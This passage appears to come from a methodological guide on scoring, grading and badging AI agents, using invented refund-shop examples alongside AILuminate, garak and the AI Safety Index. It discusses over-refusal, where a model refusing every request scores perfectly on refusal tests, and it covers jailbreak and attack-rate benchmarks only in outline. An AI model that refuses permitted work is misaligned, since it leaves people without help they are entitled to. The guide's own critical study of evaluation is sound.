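A violation rate gives the same weight to a missing apology and a leaked customer database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore have the judge grade the severity of each violation as low, medium or high, scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If a task has several violations, only the worst counts. Harm severity is then 1 minus the average score for the tasks with a violation.

This average can get worse even when an agent improves. Suppose an agent commits a low-severity violation in 40 of 1,000 tasks and a high-severity one in another 10. The average severity is 0.4, so the agent scores 0.6. If the developer eliminates all 40 low-severity violations, the average severity rises to 1 and the score drops to 0. The agent now does less harm, but a reader who saw only the harm-severity score would think it does more. A report should therefore give the number of tasks at each level of severity,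 along with the total.

With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, one high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. If a low-severity violation costs the shop 5 euros of staff time and a leak of customer data costs 5,000, the ratio of their weights should be 1,000 to one. No set of weights will suit every organisation, but a shop can at least compare the weights with its own costs.

### Why a refusal rate misleads

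Many safety tests give a model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. If the tests contain no harmless requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety evaluation should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Refusing can make harm more likely. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the company's example of conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses all of them could do well on a refusal test and still fail to direct someone in crisis to human help.

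According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic also asks researchers to count both harm and excessive refusal as failures.

Suppose the shop tests three agents on 100 requests from people who want somebody else's refund and 200 genuine requests that an agent should grant.

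| Agent | Fraudulent requests refused | Genuine requests refused | Share of all requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Cautious | 97 of 100 | 60 of 200 | 52% |
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | 10 of 200 | 33% |

The agent that refuses everything looks best if only fraudulent requests are scored. The overall refusal rate is also a poor measure. The correct rate for these requests is exactly a third, and the lenient agent matches it despite making 20 mistakes.

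The choice between the cautious and the lenient agent depends on how common fraud is among live requests. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, the cautious agent stops less than one more fraud per 1,000 requests than the lenient agent, but turns away about 250 more honest customers. If half of the requests were fraudulent, the cautious agent could be worth the extra complaints.

The best response is often to help only in part. Ryan reports that in biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that could enable harm. A program that searches for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" cannot judge these answers. Graders need a description of what a good response contains, written with people who know the subject.

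A refusal test with one message per conversation also misses gradual escalation. Anthropic warns that a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. The harmful-response rate also depends on whether testers count messages or conversations. If a model gave a harmful answer to 2% of messages at random, about 10% of five-message conversations would contain one. If a user deliberately escalated, later messages would be more dangerous than earlier ones, so testers have to run whole conversations to find the rate per conversation.

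### Putting measures on one scale

A tester combining pass rates, violation rates and costs has to put them on the same scale, a step called normalisation. One common method gives the worst system in the comparison 0 and the best 1, with the others in between. A system's score then depends on which other systems are in the comparison.

Suppose each measure is rescaled so that the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and accuracy and cost are then averaged with equal weights. An accurate agent that passes 90% of tasks at 50 cents per run and a cheap one that passes 80% at 30 cents both score 0.5. Adding a third agent that passes 60% at 50 cents raises the cheap agent's rescaled accuracy from 0 to 0.67, so its combined score rises to 0.83 while the accurate agent stays at 0.5. If the third agent instead passes 90% at 1.30 euros, the accurate agent rises to 0.9 and the cheap one stays at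 0.5. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100% for accuracy and an agreed maximum cost, would stop a third agent from changing the scores of the first two.

Rabanser and colleagues use fixed formulas, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. But a score of 0.6 means different things on different measures. For robustness, it means accuracy fell by 40% under stress, and for resources, it means the variation in cost was about half the average cost. The overall score treats these as equally bad, but nobody has shown that they are.

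Dividing by normal accuracy also hides some changes. If rewording the instructions makes 28 tasks fail and 28 others pass, prompt robustness is a perfect 1, even though the shop's customers would get different results depending on how they phrase a request.

### Choosing weights

Equal weights are a choice like any other. Rabanser and colleagues average three dimensions:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

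Consistency is an average of outcome, action and resource consistency, and robustness is an average of its three measures. Predictability is just the Brier score, which therefore makes up a third of overall reliability, while outcome consistency makes up a ninth. If the steady and erratic agents were otherwise equal, their overall scores would differ by only 0.05, even though their pass^5 scores are 87% and 50%.

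A measure's influence on a ranking also depends on how much the systems' scores on it differ. Most models in the study scored close to 1 on tool faults and environment changes. Those two measures make up two thirds of the robustness score but do little to distinguish the models, so most of the differences in robustness come from the prompt measure.

Different weights can put different systems first. The three agents below are invented.

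| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Score with equal weights | **0.81** | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Score if consistency counts for half | 0.76 | **0.81** | 0.78 |
| Score if robustness counts for half | 0.84 | 0.79 | **0.85** |

In the last two rows of scores, each remaining dimension has a weight of one quarter. A developer could truthfully advertise any of the three agents as the most reliable by choosing suitable weights after the test.

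One remedy is to try every possible set of weights. Agent X comes first in about 40% of them, Y in 32% and Z in 28%. Readers can see from these shares that the ranking depends mostly on priorities. If one agent had come first in 95% of cases, its position would depend much less on the choice of weights.

### Averages, minimum rules and separate limits

Averaging two measures lets a good result on one offset a bad result on the other. The shop's composite score of 92 is the average of its pass rate and the share of runs without a flag, so the score would stay the same if 15 more of the 1,500 runs passed and 15 more were flagged. Few shop owners would accept that trade if the additional flags were for payments to strangers.

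Under other formulas, a high score on one measure makes up less for a low score on another. If an agent scores 1 on one measure and 0.2 on another, the average is 0.6. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, is 0.45. A minimum rule takes the lowest score, 0.2. Of the three agents above, Y would rank first under the minimum rule, with a lowest score of 0.75.

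A minimum rule suits a system that is only as good as its weakest part, but it ignores improvements everywhere else. Random error also biases the combined score downward. If an agent's true score is 0.80 on each of three measures, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate will average about 0.76. Adding more measures would lower this average further.

Separate limits are often better for serious harm. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation regulators classify hazards from minor to catastrophic and set a target probability for each class. Catastrophic failures should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and punctual flights can't make up for missing that target. The shop could set one limit for severe violations and another for mild ones, then compare only the agents that meet both. It would need enough runs to test each limit, since even 1,500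 runs with no severe violation can't rule out a rate of 0.1%.

### Why safety stays outside the overall score

The reliability study leaves safety out of its overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of consistency, predictability and robustness, and does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks, giving it a safety score of 0.99. If safety were averaged equally with the other three, the agent's overall score would rise from 0.80 to 0.8475. Eliminating all the catastrophes would add only another 0.0025, half as much as raising consistency by 0.02.

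Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. But the safety score that they calculate is also an average, and it has the same weakness:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those tasks)

Three very different records give the same result.

| Violations in 1,000 tasks | Calculation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of high severity | 1 − 0.01 × 1 | 0.99 |
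| 20 of medium severity | 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 40 of low severity | 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 | 0.99 |

If a low-severity violation costs the shop 5 euros and a high-severity one costs 5,000, the 40 low-severity violations cost 200 euros and the ten high-severity ones cost 50,000. A hard limit on the safety score would treat the two agents alike.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends measuring risk as probability times severity, a long-standing definition, instead of counting safe and unsafe answers. This improves on a count that treats every violation as equal, especially if the severity weights reflect real losses. But even accurate weights give only the expected loss, which doesn't distinguish many small losses from one large one. A shop that could survive a hundred losses of 500 euros might not survive one of 50,000. The safety score is therefore safer to use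 alongside a table of violations by severity, which the reliability study also provides for τ-bench.

### When a composite is worth having

Composite scores have advantages. A buyer who compares 40 agents on 12 measures has 480 numbers to read. Without an agreed way to combine them, the buyer may look only at the most familiar measure, which is usually the pass rate. Including consistency in a composite score gives developers a reason to make their agents more consistent. A composite score also makes selective reporting harder, because many developers could otherwise pick one of the 12 measures on which their agent leads.

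A composite can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see in separate results. Rabanser and colleagues could compare reliability with accuracy across 15 models because they had one number for each. If several measures capture the same property with independent errors, their average is more precise than any one of them. This does not hold if the measures capture different properties, as a pass rate and a violation rate do.

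Whether a composite score is defensible depends mainly on the decision it informs. A buyer narrowing 40 agents to five can use a rough ranking, because an agent wrongly placed fourth instead of second will still get a closer look. A regulator deciding whether an agent may act without supervision needs the separate results. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to change the weights to suit their purpose and to examine the measures that matter most for it. They note that a brainstorming tool should vary its answers, so a high consistency score would be a drawback.

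The tester should choose the measures, scales and weights before seeing the results, and explain the weights in terms of that decision. A shop that lets its agent act alone might give consistency half the weight, because nobody will catch the occasional failure. The report should show every component next to the composite, with the range of ranks each agent gets under other reasonable weights. It should also give a margin of error. If each score could be off by 0.03, agent X's lead over agent Z under equal weights, 0.81 to 0.80, is no reason to prefer X.

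Even a well-designed composite score can lose its value once developers train for it, because they will tend to improve whatever raises it with the least effort. In the reliability formula, better confidence ratings would raise the score three times as much as an equal gain in outcome consistency, but customers would still get a different answer each time they asked. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise the scores without fixing the underlying failures. A tester can make this harder by using new tasks in each round and comparing the scores with the agent's record in live use.

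## Grades and status badges

Grades and status badges are for people who must decide quickly and won't read a table of results. A grade is one of a few ordered labels, while a badge shows only a state, such as "passing" or "certified".

To make a grade, a tester chooses a measure and sets the cut-offs. The refund shop gives a B for passing at least 85% of tasks and an A for at least 95%, so the new version of its agent, which passed 261 of 300, gets a B. An agent that passed 284 tasks, 23 more, would also get a B, while one that passed 254, only seven fewer, would get a lower grade.

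The shop's scale is absolute because its cut-offs are fixed numbers. On a relative scale, the cut-offs depend on how other systems perform.

### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chat systems from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. According to MLCommons, the official test has 12,000 unpublished prompts per language, covering twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and breaches of privacy. A group of language models judges which responses break the benchmark's rules. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, says the overall grade should help nontechnical people decide whether to buy, release or permit a system.

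The grade depends mainly on a ratio:

ratio = system's share of violating responses / reference system's share

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of responses violate the rules, whatever the reference does |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

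The top grade is therefore absolute, and the other four are relative to a reference score. MLCommons takes this score from the two best-scoring systems that have relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It uses the worse of their scores, so at least two such systems always get Good or better.

The grade applies to a complete system, including any filters. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems built on models from 2024. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large was graded Fair without an output filter and Good with one, so a buyer needs to know whether the system has a filter, as well as the model's name, to look up its grade.

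The test behind the grade also simulates only people with little or moderate knowledge who send a single message, not experts who adapt their attacks to the system. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* added known attack techniques to the prompts and graded 39 unnamed systems again. Thirty-five got a lower grade than before, six of them by two levels, and none scored above Good.

Errors by the judge can change a grade too. AILuminate's developers designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it flags many harmless responses. They argue that this affects a ratio much less, because the judge makes the same mistakes with the reference, but the mistakes don't cancel out completely. Suppose 1% of a system's responses and 2% of the reference's are violations, and the judge catches all of them but also flags 2% of harmless responses. The judge then flags 2.98% and 3.96%, which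 gives a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.5. These false flags pull every ratio towards 1, which makes good and bad systems look more alike. The developers acknowledge that the margin of error for one result can span several grades.

### When the reference changes

A relative grade can change even if the system stays the same. Suppose a chat system breaks the rules in 4% of its responses every time MLCommons tests it. The figures in this table are invented.

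| Reference's share of violations | Ratio | The system's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.44 | Very Good |
| 4% | 1.0 | Good |
| 2.5% | 1.6 | Fair |
| 1.3% | 3.1 | Poor |

A system can improve and still get a worse grade. If its developer cuts violations from 4% to 2% while the reference drops from 4% to 1.3%, the system goes from Good to Fair. A customer who saw only the two grades would think the developer had let the system become less safe.

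MLCommons wants the standard to rise in this way as small open models become safer. Fixed cut-offs on an absolute scale can instead become so easy that every product gets the top grade. A relative grade helps a buyer choose among the products on the market. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether any of them is safe enough, because the best of several unsafe systems can still get a good grade.

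The scale on the jailbreak results page puts the cut-offs at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that about 15.4% of the reference's responses were violations. A system could therefore get Good even if more than a fifth of its responses were violations. The prompts are attacks, so this rate doesn't apply to the system's ordinary answers, but a reader who sees only "Good" is unlikely to guess such a high number. A report with relative grades should print the system's rate and the reference's rate next to the grade.

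### garak's levels

garak is an open-source program that attacks a language model with many kinds of prompt and counts how many attacks succeed. For each kind of attack it gives two levels from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), one absolute and one relative. The relative level compares the model's pass rate, meaning the share of attacks that failed, with the pass rates of a group of other models:

Z-score = (model's pass rate − group's average) / group's standard deviation

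On the relative scale described in garak's *Reporting*, the bottom 15% is rated terrible, the middle 10% average and the top 15% great. If pass rates follow a bell curve, "great" starts at a Z-score of about 1.

Suppose a model withstands 72% of attacks of one kind, and the comparison group averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model's Z-score is 1.2, which puts it in the top level. If garak's developers then switch to a newer group that averages 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points, the Z-score drops to about −0.4, which is below average, even though the model still withstands 72% of the attacks.

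The choice of group therefore matters. According to garak's *Calibration*, the developers look for recent models of various sizes, with no more than two from the same provider, and prefer open-weight models because they are easiest to test. They acknowledge that old models make the comparison too easy, but that changing the group frequently makes it hard to compare scans. Because of the preference for open weights, the group may not represent the commercial models a buyer is considering.

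garak partly makes up for the weakness of each scale by using both. When it combines the absolute and relative levels, it takes the lower one. A model can't hide a low pass rate behind even weaker competitors, or a poor position behind a test that almost every model passes.

Users can also get a single composite score for a whole scan. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns them never to rely on it in place of the full results. The score is deliberately unstable, and the same model will most likely do worse on a later version of garak. Scores are therefore comparable only if the scans used the same version and configuration. The program prints a checksum, a short code computed from other data, and scores with different checksums are not comparable.

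### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of systems. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The evidence included company documents, benchmark results, news reports and survey responses from five companies.

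Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. They judged the companies against absolute standards, but each could decide how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. On its scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B− 2.7. The published grades are consistent with rounding the averages down.

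| Company | Score | Grade | Distance to the next grade up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.29 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 0.38 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.13 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.37 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C, although OpenAI's score is much closer to a C+ than to Google DeepMind's score. If all seven experts graded every domain, about three of them would have had to raise OpenAI by one step in one domain for it to get a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, and nobody can tell from the letters alone how much of the drop, if any, came from worse conduct and how much came from changes to the assessment. The experts did criticise OpenAI for weakening earlier commitments, but the institute had also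 added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert was new to the panel.

The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves, so it has to assume that it is true. Its indicators also reflect its own views about what a responsible company does. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Someone who rejects that call could accept all the evidence and still give different grades.

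These grades are informative about a supplier's policies and openness, but they aren't product grades. A refund agent built on a model from a company with a C+ could still pay the wrong customers.

### Levels set by judgement

A developer may assign a level without being sure that the model meets its threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to the system card, OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

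This is a sensible way to set safeguards. If OpenAI wrongly treats a model as High, some users face unnecessary restrictions, but if it treats a dangerous model as safe, criminals may use it to attack computer systems. However, readers may mistake the label for a test result. A journalist might write that tests found the model above the threshold, or a researcher might enter the date in a dataset of measured capabilities. The label should therefore state its basis, for example "High, as a precaution". The record behind it should state the threshold, the evidence on each side, who made the decision and what new evidence would change it.

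It also matters who can overrule the decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. A reader who knows only the final level can't tell whether the leaders followed the group's advice.

The safeguards for a level can also depend on what competitors do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that let a company reduce its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The company's model could then keep its level with less protection than before.

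Levels for agents may involve judgement as well. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes levels from R0 to R5, which an agent reaches separately for each task. People decide qualitatively when an agent has done well enough on research benchmarks to leave R0. At R1 the agent can do the task, and at R2 it stays within its limits. R3 covers confidentiality, control by the user and unusual situations, R4 covers resistance to attack, and R5 covers consistent and helpful behaviour. To save money, testers would build the test for each level only once some agent was ready for it. A buyer would therefore need to know whether an agent at R1 has failed the R2 test or whether there is no R2 test for that task yet.

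### Results close to a cut-off

Even a carefully chosen cut-off will sort some agents wrongly because test results vary by chance. The shop's badge reads "passing" if the agent passes at least 85% of 300 tasks, which is 255. Suppose that the shop writes 300 new tasks for every test, and that each task is an independent draw with the same chance p of success. The chance of clearing the bar is then:

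P(at least 255 passes) = sum over k from 255 to 300 of C(300, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tasks the agent passes. An agent with a true pass rate of 87% deserves the badge but misses the bar in 13.3% of tests, while one with a true pass rate of 83% doesn't deserve it but clears the bar in 20.0% of tests.

Retesting makes the second mistake much more common. If the shop tests the 83% agent up to five times and stops at the first pass, the chance of a badge is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The shop may run the fifth test honestly, but readers will misunderstand a pass unless the shop also reports the four earlier failures.

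| Rule | Agent with a true rate of 83% gets the badge | Agent with a true rate of 87% gets the badge |
|---|---|---|
| One test of 300 tasks | 20% | 87% |
| Up to five tests, stopping at the first pass | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Five tests, with all 1,500 tasks counted together | 2% | 99% |

The last two rules can require the same number of tests, but under the last one the extra tests reduce both errors. The shop should therefore decide on the number of tests in advance and count them all. If it fixes a fault, the repaired agent is a new version and its count can start again. A change made only to justify another attempt should not reset the count.

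Attackers also benefit from retrying, and garak measures this with hit@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt gets past a model's defences.

These numbers change if the shop keeps the same 300 tasks, because only variation between runs can then change the result. A steady agent that always fails the same 51 tasks scores 83% in every test and never gets the badge. An erratic agent with an 83% chance of passing each task has the same chance of getting the badge as it would with new tasks. The coding models that Zhou and colleagues tested were closer to the steady agent, with about 74% of the variation coming from differences between tasks. If the shop's agents are similar, one that averages 83% on these tasks gets the badge in about 5% of tests, or 22% of the time if the shop tries up to five times. One that averages 87% fails to get the badge in 1% to 2% of tests.

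However, if the shop reuses a fixed set of tasks, any luck in choosing them affects every repeat of the test. With the same share of variation, an agent whose true rate on all similar requests is 83% would average 85% or more on about one in seven sets of 300 tasks. If the shop happened to write such a set, the agent would usually earn its badge each time the shop repeated the test. New tasks are therefore better for a badge that buyers rely on.

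A stricter rule is to award the badge only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above the bar. Under Wilson's method, an agent would need to pass 268 of the 300 tasks. The 83% agent would almost never get the badge, but the 87% agent would get it in only 13% of tests. The shop would need about 2,400 tasks to give the 87% agent an 80% chance of getting the badge.

With only 300 tasks, it is more honest to add a third state. The badge could read "passing" at 268 or more tasks, "failing" at 242 or fewer, and "too close to call" in between. Both of the shop's versions, with 249 and 261, would be too close to call. Under the simple rule, the badge would have changed from "failing" to "passing", even though neither result clearly shows which side of the bar the agent is on.

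### How a badge goes out of date

A web page can show a badge as a fixed image, which stays the same until somebody replaces it, or load it from a server that looks up the latest result. A badge loaded from a server updates automatically, but only after an event its designers chose. If that event is a new test and nobody runs one, the badge keeps showing the last result.

Suppose the shop tests its agent in June and publishes a "passing" badge. In July it switches to a newer model, and in August an engineer gives the agent a tool that changes delivery addresses. The badge still reads "passing", which was true of the June version, but nobody has tested the agent that customers now use.

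The simplest remedy is to tie the badge to a fingerprint, a short code computed from the agent's model version, instructions, tools and settings. A program compares the live agent's fingerprint with that of the tested one and withdraws the result if they differ. This doesn't work if the shop rents a model and the provider changes it without changing its name. The shop would then need to run a small set of tasks every day to detect changes in behaviour.

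A badge should also expire after a fixed period, because customers and attackers change even if the agent does not. No formula gives the right period, but natural limits include a refund policy change every January and the release of a new version of the test. A shop with no better information could start with 90 days and shorten the period if retests often give a different result.

Under MLCommons' terms, set out in the *AILuminate* paper, companies must declare that results from withdrawn versions of the benchmark are obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. A company that advertises a grade may not change the system's instructions, weights or safety features. If it adds a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), it must describe the resulting system as untested. MLCommons relies partly on company declarations to enforce these terms, and can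 respond to a breach with a public correction or a permanent ban.

MLCommons also controls how companies quote a grade. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require them to state the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the name of the system and the date they looked up the result. Companies may compare official results only if the benchmark, version and language are the same. They may not publish results from the practice tests, which stops a developer from practising many times and advertising the best attempt. MLCommons can impose these conditions because it owns the AILuminate trademark. The shop has no such control over people who copy its "passing" badge, so the important details need to be in the image as well as on the page it links to.

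Readers also need to know who issued a badge. A company that issues a badge for its own system has an interest in a good result, and so might an outside auditor or certifier whose income comes from the companies it checks. Even when the issuer is honest, the published grades may be selective. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose whether to appear in its first results, so a missing grade was not evidence that a system had done badly.

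### Evidence from restaurants, websites and software

Researchers have studied grades and badges in other fields for much longer. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie examined Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. They compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change, and also compared the admissions with those in other parts of California. Inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

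The health result has not held up well. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more data and found the same drop in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The original study is still evidence that businesses respond to visible grades by raising their scores, but it is weak evidence that the grades made people safer.

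Ho had already questioned hygiene grades in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which used more than 700,000 inspections from ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, almost every restaurant had an A, so the grade did little to help customers choose. In New York, a restaurant's score at one inspection poorly predicted its score at the next. Restaurants there that missed an A also got a second inspection before the city issued their grade. Ho found that disputes over grades took up time that inspectors could have spent on more serious hazards.

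The problems with cut-offs probably apply to AI agents too, because developers also want the top grade and results also vary between tests. The comparison is imperfect, because a public inspector can walk into a kitchen unannounced, whereas most testers need the developer's cooperation. A tester can also run the same version of an agent on hundreds of tasks, while an inspector sees a kitchen on one day.

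Evidence from website privacy seals suggests that badges can attract untrustworthy applicants. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites that had a seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular sites. It measured trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked sites for problems such as unwanted software and spam. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. Edelman argues that TRUSTe checked applicants too little, so dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did not show the same pattern.

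This result should also apply to AI badges that a developer can get by filling in a form or choosing its own test. It is less relevant to a badge that depends on a difficult test with unpublished tasks, since a bad agent would usually fail. Another limitation is that TRUSTe's seal concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor looked mainly for other kinds of abuse. A site could keep its privacy promises and still distribute unwanted software, but many visitors would have taken the seal to mean that the site was safe in general.

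The most encouraging evidence comes from software. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (2018), Trockman and colleagues surveyed developers and analysed 294,941 packages from npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code. Badges that displayed the result of an automatic check were mostly reliable. For example, packages with a test coverage badge tended to have more tests, and those with a badge for up-to-date components tended to have more recent ones. Improvements seen after maintainers added a badge did not always last.

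Technically, these badges are the closest to the shop's. But the study shows only a correlation, which may arise because careful maintainers are more likely to add badges. Software checks also tend to give the same result when repeated on the same code, whereas agent tests do not. An automatic badge for an agent could therefore be up to date but wrong because the test happened to use unrepresentative tasks.

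### A specification for a badge

The shop could keep the following entries in a machine-readable file and generate the badge from them. The values are invented.

| Entry | The shop's badge |
|---|---|
| Version | Refund agent 2.0, with a fingerprint of its model, instructions, tools and settings |
| Test | English refund test, version 1, with 300 tasks from honest customers |
| Date of test | 10 June |
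| Issuer | The shop, which also built the agent |
| Result | 261 of 300 tasks passed on the first run: 87%, with a 95% interval of 83% to 90% |
| Bar and rule | 85%; "passing" only if the whole interval is above it |
| Attempts | First test of this version |
| State | Too close to call |
| Expiry | 8 September, or any change to the agent or the refund policy |
| Record | Link to the evaluation record, including the 45 flagged runs |

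A small image can't fit all of this, but it could read "Refund test v1, agent 2.0: 87% (83–90%), too close to call, tested by the shop, valid to 8 September" and link to the rest. The file for a relative grade would also need the reference system's name, version and result. The file for a level set by judgement would need the reasons for the decision instead of an interval.

The badge also needs an "unknown" state, which should be the default. It applies before the first test, after the expiry date, when the fingerprint no longer matches, and when the server can't find the record. The badge has to show the word "unknown", because a blank space could look like a loading error and the old label would mislead people. "Unknown" should also look different from "failing", or the shop would have a reason to delay harmless updates to keep its badge. When the shop switches to a newer model in July,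 the badge changes to "unknown" that day and stays there until someone tests the new version.

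## Trend charts

Unlike a badge, which shows only the latest result, a trend chart also shows earlier ones, so an engineer can see whether an agent is getting worse and a buyer can see whether a supplier's products are improving. But the line can also move by chance or because the testers changed the test.

### What has to stay fixed

Two points on a chart are comparable if the agent is the only thing that changed between them. In each invented case below, the shop's customers use the same agent before and after.

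| What the shop changes in its test | What happens to the line |
|---|---|
| Tasks: it adds 50 dishonest customers, and the agent handles 30 of them correctly | The pass rate falls from 87% to 83% |
| Harness: it stops runs after 40 steps instead of 30 | Runs that need 35 steps now pass |
| Judge: a newer judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs instead of 2% | The flag rate falls from 3% to 2% |
| Settings: it halves the reasoning that the model may do during tests | The agent fails more of the hard tasks |
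| Scoring rule: it counts nine passes that contain a violation as failures | The pass rate falls from 87% to 84% |

A test can also change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it. The provider of a rented judge model may update it. The answer key can also go out of date, because an order dated 10 May is inside the 30-day refund period on 1 June but outside it on 15 June.

The shop can look for such drift by having the judge score the same 200 stored transcripts every month. If the verdicts change by more than they usually do between repeat scorings, the judge has probably changed. The shop can similarly rerun an old version of the agent to check for drift in the tasks and the harness.

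### Marking a break

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score, and 53 on version 4.3. The model had not changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests.

One of the new tests is GDP.pdf, which consists of questions about long professional documents. A task earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra first with just 33.2%. For version 4.3, Artificial Analysis also upgraded the coding test Terminal-Bench and added a test of workflow automation. Harder tests lower a model's average even if the model hasn't changed. In an index of ten equally weighted tests, replacing a test on which a model scores 80 with one on which it scores 33 lowers its overall score by 4.7 points.

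Suppose a later model scores 58 on version 4.3. A line from Astra's 61 to this 58 would show a decline, even though the later model scores five points higher when both are on the same scale. Comparing models within one version avoids this problem. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both on the new scale.

The chart's author should mark a break by ending the old line at its last result and starting a new one in a different colour. A vertical line between them can show the date and reason, such as "10 September: 50 dishonest customers added". The evaluation record should also store the test version with every result, so that the charting software can avoid joining points from different versions.

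### Linking the old and new series

Testers can link two series by running some of the same models on both tests, but one shared model is not enough. Astra's drop from 61 to 53 could mean that the new version lowers every score by eight points or by 13%. A model that scored 40 on the old version would then get 32 or about 35 on the new one. It could also get a different score altogether if it did unusually well on the new tests. Rerunning the old models is therefore safer than converting their scores.

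METR's chart of time horizons (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent completes half the time) is a good example of a documented break. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, and raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved to a different harness.

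METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models on the old chart. It left out others because they were no longer available, needed a substantially different harness, or were far behind the best models of their time. It kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used a separate colour to show that they came from the old test.

Because METR had changed the tasks and the harness together, it also tested them separately. It ran five models in both harnesses on the old tasks, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old harness. It also ran three models in both harnesses on the new tasks, and each model's time horizon was very similar in the two. METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation explained most of the changes in its estimates.

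The shop could do the same on a small scale. Its current version passes 87% of the old 300 tasks and 83% of the new 350. If the next version passes 86% of the new 350, it has gained three points. If the shop had not run the current version on both sets, the pass rate would seem to have fallen by one point.

A link between old and new test results has its own margin of error. If the shop replaced all 300 tasks, and the same version passed 87% of the old set and 83% of the new, the four-point difference would have a margin of about 5.7 points either way. Using this difference to convert old results would add that error to every comparison across the break.

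### The fitting window

METR summarises its chart with a doubling time. If the time horizon starts at H and doubles every T days, then after t days:

time horizon = H × 2^(t/T)

The estimate of T depends heavily on which years METR includes.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the old estimates for the three earliest models | 3.6 times |
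| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
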